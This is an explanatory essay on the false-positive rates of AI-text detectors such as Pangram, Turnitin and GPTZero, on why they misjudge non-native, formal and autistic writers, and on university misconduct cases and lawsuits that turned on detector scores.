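Pangram's training method may explain its low rates. Emi and Spero train a classifier and run it on a large pool of human texts, including 165,000 by people writing English as a second language. They collect the texts it wrongly flags, have a language model write a close counterpart to each, and retrain the classifier on both. After this step, the share of texts wrongly flagged fell from 1.44% to 0.01% for second-language writing and from 0.75% to 0.04% for student writing. The two categories differ in more than first language, but the change suggests that a developer who looks for false flags on a group's writing can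 remove most of them.

Turnitin first studied the question in 2023. In *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, Adamson sampled up to 2,000 texts for each combination of first language and length. He found no significant difference between learners and native writers among texts of at least 300 words. The gap was wider among texts of 150 to 300 words, and the error rates were well above Turnitin's target of 1%. Turnitin doesn't score texts under 300 words, so its finding of no bias depends partly on excluding shorter texts, where bias is more likely.

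The 2024 test was large enough to rule out a gap like the one in 2023 for that version of Turnitin on that kind of writing. If about half of the 9,000 texts came from each group, the margin of error on the gap would be roughly 0.4 percentage points. But both groups' rates were higher than the 0.51% that Turnitin measured on 719,877 student papers from before 2019, so the type of writing may have mattered more than the writer's first language.

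Adamson notes that most of the learners' texts in the 2023 study were short school-level tasks, because he had no comparable public collection of full-length university papers. Many of Turnitin's customers, however, are universities. The detector has also changed since these tests. According to its current FAQ, Turnitin adopted a new model architecture for English in October 2026 and checks every new version against more than 700,000 older papers to keep the false positive rate below 1%. The FAQ gives no separate rate for English learners.

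### An independent comparison of groups

Few independent researchers have compared how often commercial detectors wrongly flag different groups. Park and colleagues studied non-native academic writing in 2026 but tested only publicly available detectors. The admissions study by Isley and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison. They compared international and domestic applicants, and also looked at applicants who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS English test scores. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for these applicants but give no figures for the groups.

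The data rule out a large gap. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.8% of applicants in the three cycles before ChatGPT. About a fifth of all applicants submitted language scores. If that share was similar in those three cycles, the error rate for this group was at most about 4%, which is what it would be if every wrongly flagged applicant had submitted scores.

A smaller gap could easily have gone unnoticed. Judging by the published standard errors, the three early cycles had about 3,800 applicants, of whom perhaps 800 submitted language scores. At the average false-positive rate, GPTZero would have wrongly flagged only about six of those 800. Even if their true false-positive rate had been twice that of other applicants, a standard significance test would have missed the difference more than half the time.

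Like GPTZero, Pangram can label a text "mixed". In each early cycle, it wrongly labelled at least one essay "AI" for at most 0.5% of applicants. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" labels, the share rose to 6.3% in 2020, 7.2% in 2021 and 11.9% in 2022. A university that treated "mixed" labels as suspicious would have wrongly suspected about one in eight applicants in 2022.

Measured by essay, the 2022 rate was 2.8%, and the lowest rate of the three years was 1.4%. At 1.4%, Pangram would have labelled about seven of Epoch AI's 495 human passages "mixed", but it labelled none that way. The two tests used slightly different versions of Pangram, but the writers differed far more. Epoch AI chose passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Results on their polished prose are a poor guide to how a detector treats essays by ordinary applicants, around half of whom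 came from institutions outside the United States.

### Small groups, short texts and unfamiliar genres

A very low overall false positive rate limits how high the rate can be for groups of moderate size. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Emi (2025) puts Pangram's rate at 0.004% for academic essays. If that is right, a group that wrote 1% of those essays can't have a rate above 0.4%, though one that wrote 0.01% of them could still have a rate of 40%. The limit also applies only to the collection that Pangram tested. If it contained few essays by autistic students or by speakers of a particular dialect, the average is almost no evidence about their rates. Turnitin's comparisons don't give rates for these groups either, because they divide writers only by first language.

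Short texts are harder to judge. Jabarian and Imas separately examined about 160 human passages of fewer than 50 words. False positive rates on restaurant reviews reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, but there were only about 30 such reviews, so each rate reflects roughly one misclassified review. The news category seems to have had only nine passages, too few to make its false positive rate of zero informative. Originality.ai refused to score some of the passages, which is inconvenient for the user but may be the safest response.

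False positive rates also vary by genre and language. In Emi's figures, Pangram wrongly flags 0.23% of recipes, nearly 60 times its rate for academic essays. Its rate for Arabic Wikipedia articles is 0.08%, five times the rate for English ones. All of these rates are low, but a rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Emi advises against scanning bullet-point lists, very short answers and highly formulaic text such as instruction manuals.

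Detection rates can be unequal too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI texts in a benchmark of languages other than English. An institution that accepts work in several languages might therefore catch AI use more often among those who write in English.

### Human drafts polished with AI

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors treat text that a person drafted alone and then asked a language model to improve. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and the rest from 2023–25. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the older abstracts. The researchers then asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract and make it sound more human.

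| Abstracts | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–15, original | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–15, rewritten by Gemini | 64% | 38% |
| 2023–25, original | 15% | 9% |
| 2023–25, rewritten by Gemini | 80% | 49% |

Whether the flags on the rewritten abstracts are errors depends on the rules about AI use. Much of the wording came from Gemini, so a detector that looks for AI wording is working correctly when it flags them. But if a university allows students to polish their prose with AI, the same flags point to students who have done nothing wrong. Gemini could rewrite whole sentences, so the results don't apply to simple grammar correction. Turnitin says its detector usually doesn't flag spelling and grammar corrections from tools such as Grammarly, but will probably flag text from Grammarly's paraphrasing features.

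This could hurt non-native writers even if a detector never flagged unaided human work. They may have more reason to ask for help with their English, and Isley and colleagues found much heavier AI use among international applicants. Karr and colleagues make this argument, although they didn't compare native and non-native writers.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap on false positives would keep detectors from flagging light AI assistance, but raising the threshold had little effect in tests on abstracts. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent rewritten abstracts that it flagged fell from 85% to 80%. For GPTZero, the share fell from 49% to 48%. They tried no threshold above 0.7, so a much stricter one might work better.

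The flags on the recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry abstracts and 27% of the theology abstracts. More AI use in theology or a change in how theologians write could explain the difference. Bias against theologians' prose is an unlikely explanation, since Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15.

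### Publishers, conferences and Substack

Academic publishers and conferences have begun to screen submissions with these tools. The American Association for Cancer Research ran Pangram on 46,500 abstracts and 29,544 peer-review comments submitted to its journals between 2021 and 2024, according to Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*. In *EditLens Accepted Into ICLR 2026*, Pangram says it worked with the organizers of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, to identify AI-generated manuscripts and reviews.

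NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, ran Pangram on the 969 papers submitted to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram divides a paper into windows of text and flags each window with an AI probability above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. NeurIPS found that 273 papers, or 28%, scored 100%.

A paper written entirely without AI is very unlikely to score 100%, because Pangram would have to make a mistake in every window. AI polishing is a more plausible source of unfairness. An author who wrote a full draft and then had a model rewrite each paragraph could get the same score as someone who had a model write the whole paper. NeurIPS cautions that a score of 100% indicates substantive AI use in many parts of a paper, not that AI generated all of the text.

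According to *Behind the Scenes*, World History Encyclopedia's editors contact an author when Pangram detects a high chance of AI use, and the publisher stops considering authors whose work is flagged repeatedly. It acknowledges that detectors make mistakes. Requiring several flags would be a good safeguard if false flags fell on articles at random. But if a writer's habitual style causes them, the second and third flags add little evidence, and the rule will exclude the few honest writers whose work is repeatedly flagged by mistake.

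Since July 2026, readers on the newsletter platform Substack have been able to use Pangram to scan posts and comments longer than 100 words for AI writing, according to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026). Emi, however, says Pangram works best on texts of more than a couple of hundred words.

Some writers called the feature a witch hunt, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, replied that the company isn't against writers using AI, but that "people should know what they're getting". Writers can add a note explaining how they work and whether they use AI.

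Other critics doubt the advertised error rate. Straight Arrow News' *Substack's new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* gives Pangram's claim as 0.01% and notes that outside studies of similar products, such as Turnitin's, have found higher rates than advertised. The best independent check of Pangram so far supports its claim, with two false flags in 20,100 web pages, or about 0.01%. Even at that rate, readers who scanned a million human-written posts would see about 100 false flags. A reader who sees one can publicly accuse the writer immediately, whereas a university would normally hear from the student first.

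## Why do detectors mistake some human writing for machine writing?

Language models produce predictable prose, so many detectors flag text for being predictable. They don't account for people who also write predictably because they use a small vocabulary, follow a template or polish every sentence. Trained classifiers can also pick up accidental differences between the human and AI texts in their training data, such as formality or page layout.

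### Half of a likelihood ratio

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains detection with two imaginary lotteries over all possible essays. One gives each essay *x* the probability that a person would write it, and the other gives the probability that an AI would. If human and AI essays are equally common, the best possible detector chooses "AI" whenever the likelihood ratio

Λ(*x*) = *P*(*x* | AI) / *P*(*x* | human)

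is above 1. If AI wrote only one essay in ten, a ratio of 9 makes AI authorship just as likely as not.

Nobody knows either probability exactly. A perplexity detector estimates the numerator of the ratio from the probability that a language model gives to the text, and leaves out the denominator.

| Sentence | Probability if an AI wrote it | Probability if a person wrote it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
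| Stock phrase | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 2 |
| Odd phrase | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 100 |

The odd phrase is strong evidence of AI authorship, while the stock phrase is almost none. But a detector that looks only at predictability treats the stock phrase as the stronger evidence, because it is a thousand times more probable.

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, tested this explanation by gradually adding the human half back to a score based on predictability alone. The original score rated a random formal human text as more AI-like than a random informal one 78% of the time. With the human half fully restored, the figure fell to 51%, near chance. Comparison detectors such as Binoculars make a similar correction by measuring a text against a baseline. But in Smirnov's tests, the correction came with weaker detection. At the same false positive rate, Binoculars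 caught 16% of the text from AI models that were new to the detectors, while a trained classifier caught 97%.

Even if a detector had the exact probabilities of a person and an AI writing a given text, it would make mistakes, because both can write the same text. Its lowest possible average error rate would be ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. At a distance of 0.9, that rate is 5%. Longer texts usually help. According to Ghosal and colleagues, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples the number. But length doesn't correct a score that ignores how likely a person is to write the text. If someone's prose is usually predictable enough to cross the threshold, a longer essay makes a false flag more likely.

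The probability that a human would write a given text also depends on the writer. Schnell points out that it differs between a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language. A detector whose examples of human writing come from newspapers will underestimate how likely a learner is to produce plain prose, and so will overestimate the likelihood ratio. This is probably why the testing company ETS found no bias in a detector trained on real exam essays.

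### What trained classifiers inherit

Perplexity detectors falsely flag human writing because they leave out the human half, but trained classifiers don't calculate perplexity. Most start as a general language model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers. Developers then adjust the model using labelled human and AI texts. Smirnov found that the unadjusted model already places texts along a scale from unusual to typical, and that training mostly stretches this scale.

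His main evidence comes from tests on AI models that the detector had not seen in training. A simple classifier using the unadjusted model's numbers ranked a random AI text above a random human one 75% of the time. Full training raised this to 83%. Since guessing gives 50%, the unadjusted model's numbers account for about three quarters of the detector's improvement over guessing.

Smirnov then compared AI and human texts that were equally typical by the detector's internal measure. On text from unfamiliar AI models, the ranking figure fell from 85% to 58%. On news texts like those in the detector's training data, it stayed at 99%. The detector had learned other clues, but they worked only on familiar material.

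Detectors can mistake fluent, formal English for machine writing. One of Smirnov's detectors, built on a language model called ELECTRA, gave 600 formal essays by native writers a median AI score of 99.5%, but gave 90 AI-written texts a median of 10.5%. Those AI texts are an extreme case, because he had set the model that wrote them to a high "temperature", which makes it choose less likely words. At low temperature, AI text scored 92% on average.

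The share of formal essays that the ELECTRA detector wrongly flagged depended heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Formal native essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Default setting | 70% |
| Flags 1% of informal human texts | 40% |
| Catches 90% of text from familiar AI models | 5.5% |
| Catches 90% of text from unfamiliar AI models | 68% |

Smirnov warns against comparing exact rates across detectors trained in different ways, and these figures may not all come from the same training run. Still, the difference between the last two rows is large. The detector could wrongly flag fairly few formal writers as long as it only had to catch text from familiar AI models.

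### Plain prose by learners, polished prose by native writers

These results may be compatible with Liang and colleagues' finding that detectors flagged non-native writers for their simple English, since both kinds of writing can be predictable. A learner's small vocabulary makes the next word easier to guess, and a polished native essay follows the conventions that language models have learned best.

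Learners also make mistakes, which make their writing less predictable. A language model gives a low probability to a wrong verb ending or a missing article. When Smirnov corrected the grammar of non-native essays and changed little else, their AI scores rose by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was about three times the rise for writing that was already fluent, and similar edits to clean newspaper articles had almost no effect. ChatGPT's edits in the TOEFL experiment instead made the essays look less machine-written, because they replaced common words with rarer ones.

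Whether a detector flags a learner's essay therefore depends on the balance between plain words and errors. Smirnov's non-native essays came from a collection of English exam scripts, presumably with their mistakes intact. At a threshold that caught 90% of familiar AI text, his detector flagged about 0.1% of these essays and 8% of formal native essays. The TOEFL essays may have had fewer mistakes, and Liang and colleagues compared them with schoolchildren's work rather than formal adult prose.

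If this explanation is right, using a grammar checker can make a detector more likely to flag an essay the learner wrote. The checker removes the mistakes that made the essay look human and leaves the plain vocabulary.

Predictability may not explain every gap in error rates between groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes that researchers have linked low perplexity to non-native writing but have not made similar claims about autistic writing.

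### Attempts to train the bias away

Smirnov tried six families of methods to remove the bias against formal writing. None reliably lowered the false positive rate without losing the ability to detect text from unfamiliar AI models.

- **Erasing the typicality scale.** A method called LEACE removes a chosen scale from the model's internal numbers. It almost completely removed typicality, but the false positive rate on formal essays rose by 11 percentage points.
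- **Penalizing the link between score and predictability.** In one detector, the false positive rate on formal essays rose from 40% to 98%, and the detector became worse than guessing on unfamiliar AI models.
- **Training for clues that work across AI models.** In one detector, the rate fell from 69% to 63% for formal essays but rose from 34% to 77% for *New York Times* articles.

The penalty failed because it acted on differences within each group of writers. A detector can stop scoring the more predictable texts in a group higher and still score formal writers higher as a group. Combining detectors didn't help either. A weighted combination of eight wrongly flagged 20% of formal essays, compared with 8% for the best single detector.

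Adding labelled examples of formal human writing reduced the false positive rate on formal essays from 68% to 42%, at the threshold needed to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar AI models. But the benefit didn't spread to other groups. When Smirnov added only non-native essays, the rate for formal native essays rose to 72%.

Smirnov also proves a limit for detectors that score text only by how typical it is. The detection rate minus the false positive rate for a group can't exceed the total variation distance between AI text and that group's writing on the typicality scale. If the distance is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of AI text must wrongly flag at least 60% of that group's work. The proof doesn't cover detectors that use other clues, and Smirnov says he hasn't proved that every method of removing the bias must fail.

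His survey of 56 public detectors is weaker evidence than it looks. Detectors that were fairer to formal writers tended to be worse at recognizing text from unfamiliar AI models, with a correlation of −0.85, but he had excluded 20 detectors that did badly on both. That exclusion would produce a negative correlation even if the two qualities were unrelated. For example, if both were spread evenly from 0 to 1, dropping every detector that scored below 0.5 on both would give a correlation of about −0.36. The exclusion doesn't affect his other finding, that no detector did well on both measures, although one narrowly missed his cut-off for fairness.

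### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Groups of writers can always differ in ways that a comparison doesn't account for. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing manuscripts with their edited versions. They obtained 135,389 documents by non-native writers from a professional editing company, along with the versions its native-speaking editors had returned. Each pair has the same author and content. The company lets editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but forbids AI rewriting.

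The 13 detectors had false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100% on manuscripts from before ChatGPT. The same edits raised the rate for some detectors and lowered it for others.

| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100% | 100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Comparison | 19.9% | 27.3% |
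| Binoculars | Comparison | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. Elsewhere, the paper gives different rates for MAGE over the same period: 21.9% and 8.9%. Park and colleagues also say that the choice of threshold doesn't affect the changes, but that can't be right for the false positive rates, because a detector with a threshold that already flags everything can't flag more after editing.

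All four token-statistics detectors gave edited text higher AI scores, as expected if editing makes prose more predictable. MAGE's score instead fell, by an average of 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of manuscripts and 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. However, the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes, and only seven detectors' scores changed enough to matter in practice.

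The results for MAGE and RADAR are hard to reconcile with the idea that all trained classifiers mainly measure how typical a text is, because polishing a manuscript should then have raised their scores too. The editors also changed vocabulary and sentence structure, which could have raised or lowered scores. And because Park and colleagues included no AI-written manuscripts, we can't tell whether a detector that gave human manuscripts lower scores after editing would have done the same for AI text.

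### Writing conditions as another explanation

A gap in error rates between groups may come from what people were asked to write. An exam question or a company template restricts anyone's choice of words. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, studied such conditions using 1,079 AI-written and 803 human-written Russian texts. Four AI systems each worked on 45 tasks under three kinds of instructions, ranging from a neutral technical brief to a request to avoid typical features of AI writing.

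He scored the texts with a fixed index of style features, a trained classifier, a perplexity measure and another AI as a judge. When the model and task stayed the same, replacing the neutral brief with a request to avoid AI features made the text score as less AI-like on the first three measures but more AI-like with the judge. All four shifts were statistically significant but small. The index moved by 1.8 points out of 100 and the judge's score by 0.5. The judge's result is the least convincing, because the judge gave 86% of the texts one of just two scores.

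Formatting accounted for much of the effect. Without its formatting features, the style index moved in the opposite direction. In one case, removing the bold markers from a document cut the classifier's estimated probability of AI authorship from at least 97% to at most 23%, although the words stayed the same. After the bold markers were removed, the software that prepared the text no longer treated some lines as headings.

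An even easier shortcut was to separate the training texts by source, because all the human texts came from websites and other published sources, and all the AI texts came directly from the models. A classifier given only each text's source ranked every AI text above every human one, slightly better than a classifier that used 22 style features. But at a threshold of 0.5, the source-only classifier typically flagged every human text from a source that wasn't in its training data.

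Kirichenko changed the instructions only for AI systems, so his experiment doesn't show that strict instructions cause false flags on human work. The trained classifier did wrongly flag 6.6% of formal scientific texts written by humans, compared with 3.8% of human-written texts overall, which hints at such an effect. But every text he labelled formal was also scientific, so he can't separate the effect of formality from that of genre. He also rejects describing the gap as demographic unfairness.

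Other evidence also suggests that detectors respond to more than predictability. A simple classifier that Smirnov trained on character sequences, without any measure of perplexity, wrongly flagged 90% of *New York Times* articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that an open model from Pangram, using a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate, flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates rather than showing bias against bilingual writers.

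The two explanations call for different tests of the detector. If a rigid assignment causes false flags, a university needs to test the detector on answers to that assignment that students wrote themselves, whatever their first language. If learners' plain English causes them, it needs to test the detector on learners' essays. Comparing native and non-native writers on the same task would help to tell the causes apart. Even if the assignment is the cause, a group that more often faces rigid assignments will be wrongly flagged more often.

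### How some detectors avoid most of these errors

The best commercial detectors have very low false positive rates on formal prose, though Smirnov's results might suggest otherwise. Pangram, for example, flagged none of the older abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested. It also seems accurate on literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that Pangram gave an AI score of 0 to most texts by writers with graduate training in creative writing and a score of 1 to most AI imitations.

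Training data is the most likely explanation. The only remedy that worked for Smirnov was labelled human writing from the affected group, and Pangram used far more of it than he did. Emi and Spero had a pool of about 28 million human documents, including 7 million from books and 3 million scientific papers. Adding random examples soon stopped helping, and accuracy didn't rise above 98% even with a million. They made further progress with the retraining method described earlier, which concentrates on wrongly flagged human texts.

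Each AI-written counterpart matches a human text in topic and length, so the classifier can't use those features as shortcuts like the ones Kirichenko found. The false positive rate on documents kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

Detectors can still make more errors on a kind of human writing that was missing from their training data. When Emi and Spero left all emails out of the training data, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.8% of a large collection of them. After they added emails, it made no errors on a test set of 1,000. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because another part of their report gives an error rate of 0.00% for emails that were supposedly also left out of training.

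Commercial companies can also retrain their detectors whenever a new AI model appears, so the detectors encounter fewer unfamiliar models. Smirnov's worst results came from detectors tested on models that were missing from their training data. Emi and Spero tested Pangram on seven such models and caught at least 99.6% of their output, using a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. But those models came from the same period as the ones in Pangram's training data, and at least one, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

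Pangram may also keep false flags this rare by letting some AI text through. Figures in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the AI texts in RAID, a benchmark that covers many models and kinds of writing.

A detector's size may also matter. Smirnov's largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold. With a different threshold, it wrongly flagged 16% and still caught 90% of AI text. He concludes that the assumption behind his proof doesn't hold for this detector.

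His findings therefore show a real weakness in detectors trained on a narrow range of human writing, but they don't show that every detector must have it. A stronger test would run a commercial detector on formal essays from sources outside its training data and on text from a new kind of AI model released after the detector's last update. If both error rates stayed low, the result would refute the broad version of his claim.

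Detectors built in different ways may also make different mistakes. Of 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, 5,278 were flagged by both the open Pangram model and Binoculars, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Checking a text with a second detector of a different type can therefore be more informative than comparing results from the detectors of 2023, which tended to flag the same TOEFL essays.

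### Evidence that doesn't depend on style

A watermark can supply the missing half of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a human would produce the text. In the scheme that Emi and Spero describe, the AI model uses certain "green" tokens more often than chance predicts, and a detector that knows the list counts them. If half of all tokens are green, a person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones, and the chance of using 140 or more is roughly one in 100 million. If the list is random, this calculation is the same for plain and formal writers, although heavy repetition of the same phrases can make it inaccurate.

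Several open models without a watermark are already available, and paraphrasing can remove the watermark from other models' text. Ghosal and colleagues bound the detection rate for paraphrased text at the false positive rate plus the total variation distance between paraphrased and human text. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a distance of 0.1, a detector would catch at most 10.1% of paraphrased text. If some of the watermark survives paraphrasing, it can become detectable again in longer texts.

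A watermark shows at most that an AI produced some of the wording, not who used the AI or whether the rules allowed it. Schnell treats these as separate conclusions that need separate evidence. A student who used AI only for permitted language editing could hand in watermarked text, while a student who took every idea from a chatbot and rewrote them all might not.

Records made during writing, such as saved drafts, notes and digitally signed document histories, can fill some of these gaps. But Schnell notes that a valid signature doesn't prove that the recorded history is true or complete. A student could also retype an AI-written essay in a monitored editor.

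An instructor can also ask the student to explain the essay or apply its argument to a new example, choosing each question based on the last answer. This tests whether the student understands the work, which may matter more than who chose the words. But Schnell warns that performance also depends on time pressure and verbal fluency, so an oral check could put non-native speakers at a disadvantage again. Relying on written records can also be unfair, because students who draft on paper may have no digital history to show. A university that treats a missing history as suspicious will accuse some of them wrongly.

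## What happened when universities acted on detector scores?

Many misconduct cases based only on a detector score failed, either inside the university or after the student complained to an outside body. A court and an ombudsman that reviewed such cases criticized how universities had reached their decisions, but neither ruled on whether the detector was accurate. No published figures seem to exist on how many honest students universities have punished, or on whether this happens to some groups more often.

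### How small differences multiply

A university punishes an honest student over a detector score only after several steps have gone wrong. The risk is

P(punished) = P(scanned) × P(flagged) × P(referred) × P(found responsible) × P(no successful appeal)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If one group does worse at several steps, the disadvantages multiply. Suppose a detector wrongly flags two groups at the same rate, but each of the other four probabilities is 25% higher for one of them. Honest students in that group are then 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times as likely to end up punished.

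A university can avoid singling out students for checks by scanning everyone's work. Washington State University ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in the autumn of 2024, according to *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026). When instructors choose which essays to scan, they may already suspect a student before they see a score.

The later steps in a case depend on what evidence students can show and how well they can explain their work. If a student looked up synonyms or corrected their grammar with software, an honest account may sound like a confession. Appeals require time and knowledge of the rules, and a court case usually requires a lawyer.

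### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, and about 90% of them related to AI. Bergin (2025) reported these figures from internal documents in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, for Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that AI use accounted for about half of confirmed breaches.

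A quarter of 6,000 referrals would be 1,500 dismissals, a large number but well under half. Neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach proves whether the student cheated. ACU would not comment on how many students it had wrongly accused.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. AI could then account for half of the confirmed breaches only if there were at most about 1,200 breaches. Those breaches and the 1,500 dismissals would leave about 3,300 referrals without an outcome. Either the internal totals were too high, as Broadley says, or many AI referrals ended with a finding about something else or with no finding.

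Broadley also said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC suggest that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay Turnitin had marked as 84% AI-written, asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this was partly why she missed out on a graduate job.

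Integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, a practice that Broadley says has ended. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. According to the internal documents, the university had known of problems for more than a year. Students' complaints about AI accusations continued after that.

### Hearings at Washington State

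Hearing boards at Washington State found students "not responsible" in a third of the AI cases they heard between 2023 and 2025 because the instructor had submitted only a detector result. These findings reflect a lack of evidence, so some of the students may have used AI. The share could also be lower among all accusations, because students who admit using AI presumably seldom need a hearing.

Davis and Vanderbilt University both estimated their false flags, but neither counted actual errors. Davis estimates that Turnitin wrongly flagged almost 1,485 assessments in a single term, which is 1% of all those scanned. This assumes a false positive rate of 1% and no AI-written work. If AI had written a tenth of the work, and the false positive rate were the 0.51% that Turnitin measured on older student papers, there would be about 680 false flags. Vanderbilt made the same kind of estimate in 2023,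 of around 750 false flags in 75,000 papers, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026).

### Newby v. Adelphi

The court case with the fullest public record concerns Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Marber (2026) of the New York Supreme Court annulled the university's finding against him. Despite its name, that court is a trial court, so the decision doesn't bind other courts.

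In November 2024, Newby submitted an essay for a course on world civilization. A tutor from Adelphi's support program for autistic students had helped him with it. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and the professor gave it a zero and reported Newby. According to the professor, Newby denied that AI had written the essay but said he had used Grammarly. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. The university's integrity officer recorded a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. Adelphi did not suspend or expel him.

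The professor then emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed the next day, and the officer rejected the appeal two days later.

Judges in New York give private universities wide discretion over discipline. Marber could ask only whether Adelphi had acted without a sound basis in reason or the facts, and whether it had substantially followed its own rules. She found against the university on four points:

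- The professor's email undermined his own accusation, which left the finding without a valid basis.
- Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct promised.
- The integrity officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- The same officer had issued the finding and decided the appeal.

Marber ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and cancel the sanction. She denied every request she had not specifically addressed, including his request for a tuition refund.

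She did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, whether it is biased against autistic writers, or whether Newby had used AI. She also did not rule that a university may never rely on a score. The professor's email was central to her reasoning, and few accused students will have a similar email.

Her third point could also cause problems in other cases. If a university must consider any detector result a student produces, students can try several detectors and submit the most favorable score. Some detectors flag almost nothing, so a score of 0% from one of them is weak evidence of innocence.

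### Lawsuits over disability and bias

A lawsuit against the University of Michigan raises the question of bias more directly. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reprints parts of a ruling in the case. The student has generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and argues that these conditions give her writing traits that instructors could mistake for AI. The university put her on disciplinary probation and required her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She sued in February 2026 under two disability discrimination laws and the constitutional right to due process.

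Published accounts of her complaint don't name a detector. The Independent's *Student accused of using AI in essays sues for disability discrimination* reports that her lawyers claim the accusations rested on subjective judgments and "AI comparison" outputs. If so, the case is mainly about instructors' ability to recognize AI writing.

In July 2026, the judge refused to let the student sue under a pseudonym. The ruling was a procedural win for the university and didn't address whether she had used AI. It could still deter some other students from suing, because anyone who argues in that court that a disability explains their writing style will probably have to make their name public along with the accusation and the diagnosis.

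An earlier suit also alleges bias. In February 2025, an executive MBA student sued Yale, claiming that it used a biased detector to accuse him of using AI in a final exam, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025).

### Complaints to an ombudsman

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the higher education ombudsman for England and Wales, published six case summaries in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). Five concern students accused of using AI.

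| Student | Evidence against the student | Decision on the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Detector report, comparison with other work | Justified |
| International student who used Grammarly | Turnitin score, oral exam | Justified |
| International student with an outside tutor | Turnitin score, oral exam | Partly justified |
| Postgraduate with false references | Turnitin score, false references | Settled |
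| Student who admitted using AI | Oral exam, admission | Not justified |

The student with the outside tutor was a non-native English writer. After a high Turnitin score, the university questioned the student in an oral exam, then found the student guilty of undeclared AI use and collusion with another person. It made the student retake the module and lowered the overall degree mark by 10%.

The ombudsman accepted the finding of collusion, because the help the student had received went beyond the university's proofreading policy, but rejected the university's handling of the AI charge. The university claimed the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but according to the transcript, the student had described using Google to find synonyms, because English was not their first language. The university hadn't looked at notes or drafts, although it had promised in its procedures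 to ask for them. It also hadn't considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native writers.

In this last criticism, the ombudsman faulted the university for not considering whether the detector was less reliable for such writers, but did not find that it was. Aformeziem argues in *Catching the wrong students* that a substantial body of research had already shown lower reliability for them. But the best-known study, by Liang and colleagues, didn't test Turnitin, and Turnitin's own 2024 test found nearly equal error rates. A university could consider this evidence and still reasonably give the score some weight.

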